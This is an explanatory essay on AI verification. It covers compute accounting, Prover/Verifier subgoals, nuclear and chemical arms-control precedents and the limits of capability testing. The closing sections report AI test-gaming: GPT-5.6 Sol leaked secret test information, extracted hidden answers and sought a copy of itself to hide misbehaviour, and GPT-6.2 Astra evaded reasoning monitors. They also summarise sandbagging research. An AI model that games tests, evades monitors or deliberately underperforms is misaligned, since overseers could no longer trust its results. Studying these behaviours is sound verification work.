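# Should AI verification cover existing models and chips, or only future ones?

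## What would an AI verification regime check, and what counts as existing or future?

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an AI agreement follow its rules. The parties might be states under a treaty or companies under a national law, and the rules might cap the size of the largest training runs, require safety tests before a release, or ban some kinds of work. Punishing a party that breaks the rules is called enforcement and is separate from verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what a Verifier could check, including the number of AI chips in use and how much power they draw, where AI systems operate, which data went into training, and whether a system follows its declared protocols.

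No AI verification treaty is in force. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to lead to comprehensive AI governance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked.

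By the time an AI verification agreement took effect, many AI chips and trained models would already exist, including some models that anyone could download for free. Its drafters would have to decide whether to check these too, or only chips and models made later.

### How developers make a model, and how to count the work

A large language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and does arithmetic on them with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict the next token. In pre-training, a developer starts with random weights and runs trillions of tokens through the model on thousands of AI chips, which are processors built mainly for this work. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In post-training, the developer changes the weights further, using worked examples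 or rewards for good answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. A single answer takes a minute fraction of the computation that training took.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, its code and enough chips can run it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek stores most of them at four bits each, so the model takes up roughly a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that the company has put the weights online for anyone to download.

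Researchers and regulators measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: one multiplication and one addition as the text passes through the model, and about four more as the algorithm works backwards to find the adjustment.

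DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs one refinement. It has a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so 49 billion parameters do the work on any one token and the rest sit idle. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give more than 3 × 10²⁶, over thirty times too much, so an outsider who knows a model's size but not its design can greatly overestimate its compute.

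The other way to estimate training compute is to count chip time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, is the field's usual reference chip and can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second. The chips in the example therefore ran at about half their top speed. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would complete DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training in about 45 days.

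Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which computation is counted. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and V4-Pro's pre-training alone comes to 97 percent of that figure. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), the total also includes fine-tuning before release and the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, including discarded samples. It excludes failed experiments and safety tests. A small change to these rules could move V4-Pro across the threshold even if the model stayed the same.

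### Prover, Verifier and four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security: the Prover, a company or government that must show it complies, and the Verifier, a government body or independent agency that checks. The Prover begins by declaring which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it has done with them. These declarations would include model weights and training code that rivals would want to steal, so Baker and colleagues want them handled by technology that lets the Verifier run an agreed test and see only the result.

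Their framework accounts for chips because they are easier to track than electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space and, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

From there the framework is a division into cases. A Prover can break the rules in an activity that it has declared or in one that it has hidden. With a declared activity, either the declaration is false, or it is honest and the activity breaks the rules anyway. With a hidden activity, the chips that did the work are either in a cluster that the Verifier knows about or in one that it doesn't. That leaves four claims for the Verifier to establish, which Baker and colleagues call subgoals:

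- **1.A** Declared uses of chips happened as declared. This training run, on this data, really did produce this model.
- **1.B** Those uses comply with the rules, for instance because the model passes a required test.
- **2.A** The known clusters did no other large job that the Prover left out.
- **2.B** The Prover has no large hidden cluster, and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work.

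If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. If one of them is weak, a rational Prover will cheat there, so the regime as a whole is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. (Baker and colleagues note an exception: a Prover could spread small violations over several subgoals and add them up.)

A given technique usually serves only some of the four subgoals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the Verifier record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the Prover can later show that its declared work matches the traffic. This would provide evidence about known sites, but the paper's scope excludes hidden chips (subgoal 2.B), for which an agreement's treatment of existing stock matters most.

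Other researchers divide the problem in much the same way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to detect unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds the problem of confirming that the model under test is the one the Prover trained or deploys, which concerns models more than chips.

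Baker and colleagues also confine the framework to "large-scale" use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Frontier training is that big, but running a finished model need not be. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) documents one server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, a product from 2021, running the smaller of the two V4 models at up to 1,327 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests. A check that looks for thousands of chips would miss that server. Baker and colleagues concede that it is "not clear" that a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. They think only two of their six approaches might reach small deployments: security features inside the chips and taps on the network between them.

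### What falls on each side of the date

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and the technical mechanisms that do the checking. It points out that an agreement relying on a compute threshold (an amount of computation above which checks apply) must specify which types of chip to track. Such an agreement would also need a cut-off date to set when coverage begins, and that date has to be tied to some event.

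The EU's AI Act separates existing models from future ones by the date they reach the market. Models on sale in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model that had finished training by 2 August 2025 but reached the market later doesn't get that extra time. A treaty could equally use the date training starts or ends. For chips, the options are the dates of manufacture, sale and installation. The date of manufacture is the simplest, with chips built before the cutoff counted as existing and those built after it as future.

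With the date fixed, the scope question comes down to which of these six cells an agreement covers:

| | Before the cut-off date | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Where the AI chips already made are, who controls them, and what they are running | How many new chips leave the factories, where they go, and what they run |
| **Models** | Which trained models exist, who holds copies of the weights, and whether anyone is running or retraining them | Whether developers declared every large training run, and whether each run kept to the rules |
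| **Capabilities** | What existing models can do at their best, with good prompts, tools or further training | Whether a model can now do something that the rules forbid or make subject to approval |

For items in the "before" column, a Verifier has to find things that other people have already made, sold or copied. For items in the "after" column, the Verifier can be present from the start, at the factory or when a training run begins. An agreement can combine the two approaches. Scher and Thiergart would first locate chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep monitoring them, so that later accounts include the existing stock.

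### Why the line blurs

Anyone with an existing model's weights can continue training it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes post-training that adjusts all the parameters of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Whether the result counts as an existing model or a new one depends on the definition. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than one third of the original training computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a third is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some thirty times the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough mark of a general-purpose model. An outside company could therefore do a great deal of new training on a model that would still count as existing. The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Further training by that developer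 leaves it the same model, according to the law firm's comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

A chip made before the cut-off date can carry out a training run after it, so exempting old chips would leave a gap even in an agreement that limits only future training. On paper, just 5,000 H100s outside the regime could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in six or seven weeks. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared sites because, according to its notes, parties would want to know that existing chips are not being used for dangerous training.

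A new model can also get its abilities from an old one. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". DeepSeek used this method within V4, training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to match their probabilities for the next token. A teacher could predate a cut-off date and its student come after it. The student would be new by any definition, but its training run could be modest, and the European Commission leaves the computation that trained the teacher out of the student's total. On a plain reading, V4-Pro's total would also exclude the training of DeepSeek's specialists. A Verifier that correctly added up the FLOP for new runs could therefore miss much of the computation behind the student's abilities.

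Capabilities are the hardest to classify as existing or future. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of a later model performed about as well as V4-Pro's, although the table lists 8 and 16 billion active parameters for it against 49 billion for V4-Pro. The model is new, but V4-Pro could already do most of what it can do. A rule about new models would cover it, but a rule about new capabilities probably would not. Conversely, an old model given better tools or prompts may do something nobody had seen it do before, with its weights unchanged. A clause exempting "existing AI" would not settle whether either case is exempt.

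## How have arms-control treaties treated stocks that already existed?

Negotiators of nuclear and chemical treaties reached quite different decisions about the uranium, plutonium and nerve gas that states already held. A proposed ban on making more material for nuclear bombs has been stalled for three decades, partly because states couldn't agree on whether it should cover existing stocks.

### A ban on future production

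In late 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from which states make nuclear bombs. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, then asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which talks could start. Diplomats usually call the proposed ban a fissile material cut-off treaty. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that "cut-off" refers to future production, which raises the question of whether the treaty would also cover existing stocks.

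Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, recorded that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, while others wanted to include past production, and still others wanted to add matters such as how states manage the material they hold. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt held out for a mandate that explicitly included stockpiles. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India replied that the UN resolution which everyone had accepted covered only future production. (Earlier resolutions that mentioned stocks had won large majorities but never consensus.)

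The two sides also had different stakes in a ban on new production. UNIDIR (1999) reported estimates of 250 tonnes of weapons-usable plutonium and 1,700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in the states concerned. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plutonium alone would be enough for about 31,000 bombs. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have announced that they have permanently stopped production, so a ban would change little for them. Pakistan would have to stop with a smaller stock than its rival India. Non-aligned states objected that a treaty that excluded existing stocks would do nothing for disarmament.

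Shannon got his consensus by leaving open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. The mandate mentions only a ban on "production", but his report allows any delegation to raise past production during the talks. The Conference agreed in August 1998 to start negotiating, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, but those talks produced nothing. In 2004 the US government concluded that it was "not realistically possible to verify the treaty in any meaningful way", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. The US later dropped that objection, but Pakistan has blocked talks since 2009, and there is still no treaty.

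The dispute conflated counting existing stocks with reducing them. A ban on future production doesn't require countries to reduce their stocks, but it would be much easier to check if those stocks were counted. If an inspector finds enriched uranium in a country that has never declared its old stock, the country can say that it made the uranium years ago. A declared baseline makes that excuse harder to use. Similarly, the parties to an AI agreement that limits only new chips might let each other keep every old chip and still want a list of them.

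### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa's first declaration

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 has a cut-off date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, and the treaty doesn't oblige them to give up their weapons by any date. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, old or new. The date therefore divides states into two groups but doesn't exempt older uranium in countries such as Brazil or Japan.

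The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, 1 January 1967, had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by rushing to test a bomb. An AI agreement with a cut-off date some months ahead would give developers a reason to buy chips and finish training runs before that date.

A state that joins gives the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and facilities. The agency must then check that the report is correct, with everything listed present in the stated amounts, and complete, with nothing left out. Correctness is easier to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how inspectors make quick measurements of many containers to catch large thefts and precise measurements of a random sample to catch small ones. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to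 95 percent chance of detection. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards.

The same safeguards were much worse at verifying that states had declared everything. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under them without the IAEA noticing. Iraq's programme used buildings next door to ones that inspectors were visiting, and it was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then negotiated an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location and wipe surfaces to test for uranium particles. According to Baker, the agency still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a safeguards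 agreement and the protocol in force.

South Africa is the best test of a first declaration, because it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before any inspector arrived. It joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September. Four days later, the IAEA's General Conference asked for a check that the country's inventory was complete, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*. The NPT required South Africa to account for the nuclear material it now held, but not to disclose a past weapons programme, and at first the country said nothing about the bombs.

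The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes the inspectors' work over the next two years, which included 22 missions and more than 150 inspections. Their central check compared the uranium-235 that went into an enrichment plant with what came out. Enrichment separates uranium into a product rich in this isotope and a depleted remainder, but it doesn't create or destroy any of the isotope, so the amount that went in must equal the total in the product, the remainder and losses. If the records showed less coming out than going in, South Africa might have been hiding some of the product.

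In 1992 the balances didn't add up at either of the country's two enrichment plants. To investigate the pilot plant, which had produced the bomb material, inspectors made four more visits and worked through thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down. They also studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to that plant. This work resolved most of the plant's discrepancy. The IAEA then compared the declared highly enriched uranium with the most that the plant could have made, given its operating history, and found the two consistent. It gave lower priority to the second plant, which was designed for low-enriched uranium and whose discrepancy was still unresolved in September 1993.

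President de Klerk announced on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built and scrapped six complete nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. Workers had melted down the last of the uranium ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The surviving records of the bomb-grade uranium were detailed enough to match one organisation's books against another's. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme used, because staff had thought of it as ordinary metal. There were also no records of the dismantling of the first device.

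South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents on its nuclear weapons program before it announced that the program had existed. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings, and destroying the archive records after another three months. Those papers could have helped someone else build a bomb, but they were also evidence. A verifier that wanted to keep copies of old model weights as proof of what a developer once had would face the same problem.

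The IAEA said it had found "no indication casting doubt" on South Africa's statement that it had reported all the weapons uranium, and later stressed how carefully it had drafted that language. It reached even this limited conclusion with a government that opened every site it asked to see. North Korea, by contrast, was hiding something. Early inspections to check its first declaration showed that it had separated more plutonium than it claimed, but couldn't settle the true amount, and diplomats then failed to stop it from getting the bomb.

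### How exact can a reconstruction be?

A laboratory can estimate how much plutonium a graphite-core reactor made over its lifetime by analyzing samples of the graphite. This works because neutrons gradually change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, such as boron. The error is a few percent, according to published estimates. The method can't show where the plutonium went.

Written records are no more exact, even for the state that kept them. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium that the country had produced or acquired. The books and the physical inventory differed by about 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of the total, which is enough for 350 bombs by the IAEA's measure. An error of 2.5 percent on South Africa's seven devices would be less than a fifth of one device. A method that is accurate enough for a small stock can therefore be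 inadequate for a large one, so the absolute size of its error should be compared with the smallest hidden stock that would be dangerous.

### Destroying everything on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, requires a state to declare all its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. But Articles III and IV let a state exclude weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, if they stay buried, or dumped at sea before 1985. The drafters evidently thought digging up old shells would cost more than it was worth.

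The Chemical Weapons Convention eliminated the stocks its members declared, but slowly. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared total on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

Two of the declarations were incomplete. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government declared mustard-gas shells that his government had concealed. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes. Other countries helped to ship out and destroy nearly all of it. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The OPCW had set up a team in 2014 to check Syria's declaration, and ten years later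 the team was still finding gaps in it. Watching the destruction of declared stocks tells inspectors very little about undeclared ones.

### Are chips and weights like uranium?

Baker thinks the comparison holds fairly well for chips. A state can declare them by number and location, and an inspector can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Their supply chain is also far more concentrated than uranium's. A serial number tied to factory records can show whether a chip was made before or after a cut-off date, which is hard to determine for a can of enriched uranium.

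The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, rejects the analogy altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that arms control's methods of counting and capping were never designed for industrial competition over chips, factories and talent. That seems a better argument against capping AI than against counting chips. Most of what the IAEA counts belongs to civilian industry, and Baker lists this dual use among the similarities between the nuclear and AI cases.

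Chips are harder to account for than uranium. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find afterwards, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, since chips leave no residue in a hall once they are removed. His scheme relies first on watching factories and data centres so closely that no chip could reach a secret site unnoticed. That works for chips made under observation, but for older ones the Verifier would need an opening inventory, as in South Africa, built from sales and factory records that nobody kept for that purpose. Chips whose owners are unknown would be the equivalent of the missing uranium-235. If they made up one percent of a stock of 500,000 H100s, there would be 5,000 of them, enough to train another DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

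The method fails at its first step when applied to weights. The uranium balance works because uranium that leaves one place must turn up in another. A file can be copied without leaving its original location, so the Verifier has no total to balance, and finding one copy doesn't show how many others exist. Deleting weights also leaves nothing comparable to the metal that can be weighed after a bomb core is melted down. Even when the Verifier has the file, there is little in it to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Weights and code have no such outward sign of how a model will behave.

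Inspectors also have more time to catch diverted nuclear material than stolen model weights. The IAEA inspects at intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, so that it can catch a diversion before the weapon is finished. Someone who steals finished weights can copy them in hours. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that under an agreement meant to give advance warning of large training runs, detection after a model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks to run during training.

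No technical result can settle how complete verification must be. Daley's main example is the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed visits to suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

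Daley expects the same bargaining over AI and thinks it could be worse. Inspectors who learn enough about a data centre to rule out cheating may also learn what its owner most wants to hide. If the owner restricts access, doubts remain, and opponents of the agreement can cite them to demand more access. He also warns that some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting rough equality, and a country that expects a lasting lead in AI may have no reason to accept it.

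Existing model weights seem to be the part of an AI agreement that negotiators would be most tempted to leave out, as underground tests were left out of the first test ban. An agreement can survive leaving something out at first. Baker notes that nuclear safeguards began with research reactors, grew to cover every declared facility, and reached secret ones only after Iraq's hidden program was discovered. He recommends starting AI verification small, with powers that are easy to extend. That is reasonable advice for chips, since a chip left out in the first year is still a single object that inspectors might find in the fifth. It is riskier for models, because a model left out in the first year could have been copied any number of times by then.

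## Can a model's capability be measured well enough to write rules on it?

People who want limits on AI mostly worry about what a model can do, such as breaking into a power company's network or helping someone make a pathogen. Chips and training compute concern them because developers need both to build such a model. The most direct rule would restrict the ability, for example by forbidding any party to release a model that can take over a well-defended computer network without human help. That rule would apply equally to old and new models with the same abilities, and it would still apply if developers found a way to train such models with less compute.

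AI companies already set themselves rules based on capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangerous abilities and links them to safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI both wrote the thresholds and judged whether its model had crossed them. A government that distrusted OpenAI would want a measurement that its own experts could repeat.

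To measure capability well enough to write rules on it, the parties would have to agree on a set of tasks and on what counts as solving them. Testers would also have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation, by writing good prompts, supplying tools, allowing plenty of computation and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. A second team repeating the test should get about the same result, and neither the model nor its developer should be able to cheat. Even then, as Baker and colleagues point out, a Verifier could prove that a model scores below some limit without proving that the limit keeps anyone safe.

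### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The ARC Prize Foundation built it and found that people can solve every game. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human.

To play a game, a language model needs a program, called a harness, that shows it the screen, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it sees. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to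 condense long histories.

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Comparisons between models can easily mislead when the models are tested in different harnesses. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too.

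ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A rule about danger should probably use the higher score, since anyone misusing a model would want the best software for it. But the developer usually knows best how to build that software. A company selling a model wants a high score and will point out any harness that holds its model back. If a treaty restricted models that scored too high, the same company would have a strong incentive not to point this out.

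### Scoring rules and human yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. It collects software tasks, finds or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and records how often a model succeeds. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

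A treaty could rank two models differently depending on the success rate its drafters picked. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50 percent horizon, under three hours, but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon, 32 minutes.

Cheating causes more trouble still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

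| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The range in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. An agreement that banned models with horizons above 100 hours would permit Sol under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, but forbid it if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure isn't obviously right, either. If the rule concerns hacking, a model that hacks the test has shown some of the ability the rule covers.

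Scores also change when testers improve the test. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the scores of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, so researchers have little reason to be alarmed, but under a three-hour legal limit GPT-5 would have gone from legal to illegal without any change to the model.

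METR left 19 older models out of the new estimates, some of them because they were no longer publicly available. If an agreement updated its tests, someone would have to keep the old models usable so that the parties could compare them with new ones.

The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are also uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with the uncertainty in human times included. If METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst also found that counting people's failed attempts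 would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Witkin is more critical in *Against the METR graph*, objecting that METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR has acknowledged some of the second problem. A computer scores every task automatically, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These are fair reasons to doubt that a model with a 12-hour horizon could replace an engineer for 12 hours. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it is more capable than a model with a 12-minute horizon, and some rules would need only that comparison.

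### Tests that run out

A test can measure how capable a model is only if the model fails part of it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but METR couldn't tell how much better because it had too few tasks that were too hard for the model.

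Since then, models have come close to the maximum score on several other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. When models score close to 100 percent, the test can't rank them, and a model twice as capable will get about the same score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem with Zero Energy, a test it had built to last. The test simulates the computer network of a research company with strong security controls. A model has to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. The designers planted a way into AISI's earlier simulations but not into Zero Energy, so a model has to find its own. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks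 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI believes the models' real abilities probably go beyond what it measured. The test therefore had hardly any useful range between every model failing and the best models always passing.

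Test designers can respond by writing harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like that leave plenty of room for scores to rise. But the scores depend on the opinions of METR's staff, which two rival governments would find harder to accept than a result anyone can check, such as a recovered password.

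A test named in a treaty would probably become outdated while the treaty was still in force. Drafters could instead let a technical body replace tests, but governments would then be agreeing to limits they hadn't yet seen when they signed.

### Hidden ability

Every result so far depends on the model having tried. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and either the developer or the model can cause it. A developer could supply a poor harness or train the model to fail on certain topics. It could also hand over a weaker model, but that is a problem of identifying the model rather than measuring it. A model could sandbag unprompted if it recognised that it was being tested and its training had given it a reason to score low.

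Recent models show signs of recognising tests, though this alone doesn't show that they underperform on them. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it, found more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz notes a slight drop in some of the newer model's biology scores and worries about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but he says the worry is general and offers no direct evidence.

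METR found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was open enough for OpenAI to catch. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A Verifier may therefore struggle to tell an honest model from a skilled sandbagger, because both could produce the same clean record.

To study sandbagging, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Further training on a few high-quality examples of the task was often enough to recover them fully, and sometimes it unlocked other hidden abilities.

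In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, some of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, under certain conditions. A blue team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model, and better prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability. Further training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

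That last result would make it harder for an inspector to prove bad faith. It matters much less for a rule on capability, because the Verifier wants the highest score and doesn't need to know why the earlier one was lower. The experiments therefore suggest that a treaty should let the Verifier train a copy of the model before testing it. That is a lot to ask of a Prover, since a rival's experts would need some way to alter the weights, even if secure hardware kept them from copying anything. The method also needs correct examples to train on, and the Verifier may not have any for a task that no human can do.

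Both experiments also used models that researchers had trained to hide an ability in a known way. A model that learned to do this during its ordinary training might respond differently to the same methods.

Some abilities can't be tested from outside the company. The evidence of how much a model speeds up AI research, for instance, is mainly in the company's internal records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access to such records, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a foreign government would have to take them on trust.

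### Existing models keep improving

A verifier can at least test a model that exists, but the result goes out of date because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same weights.

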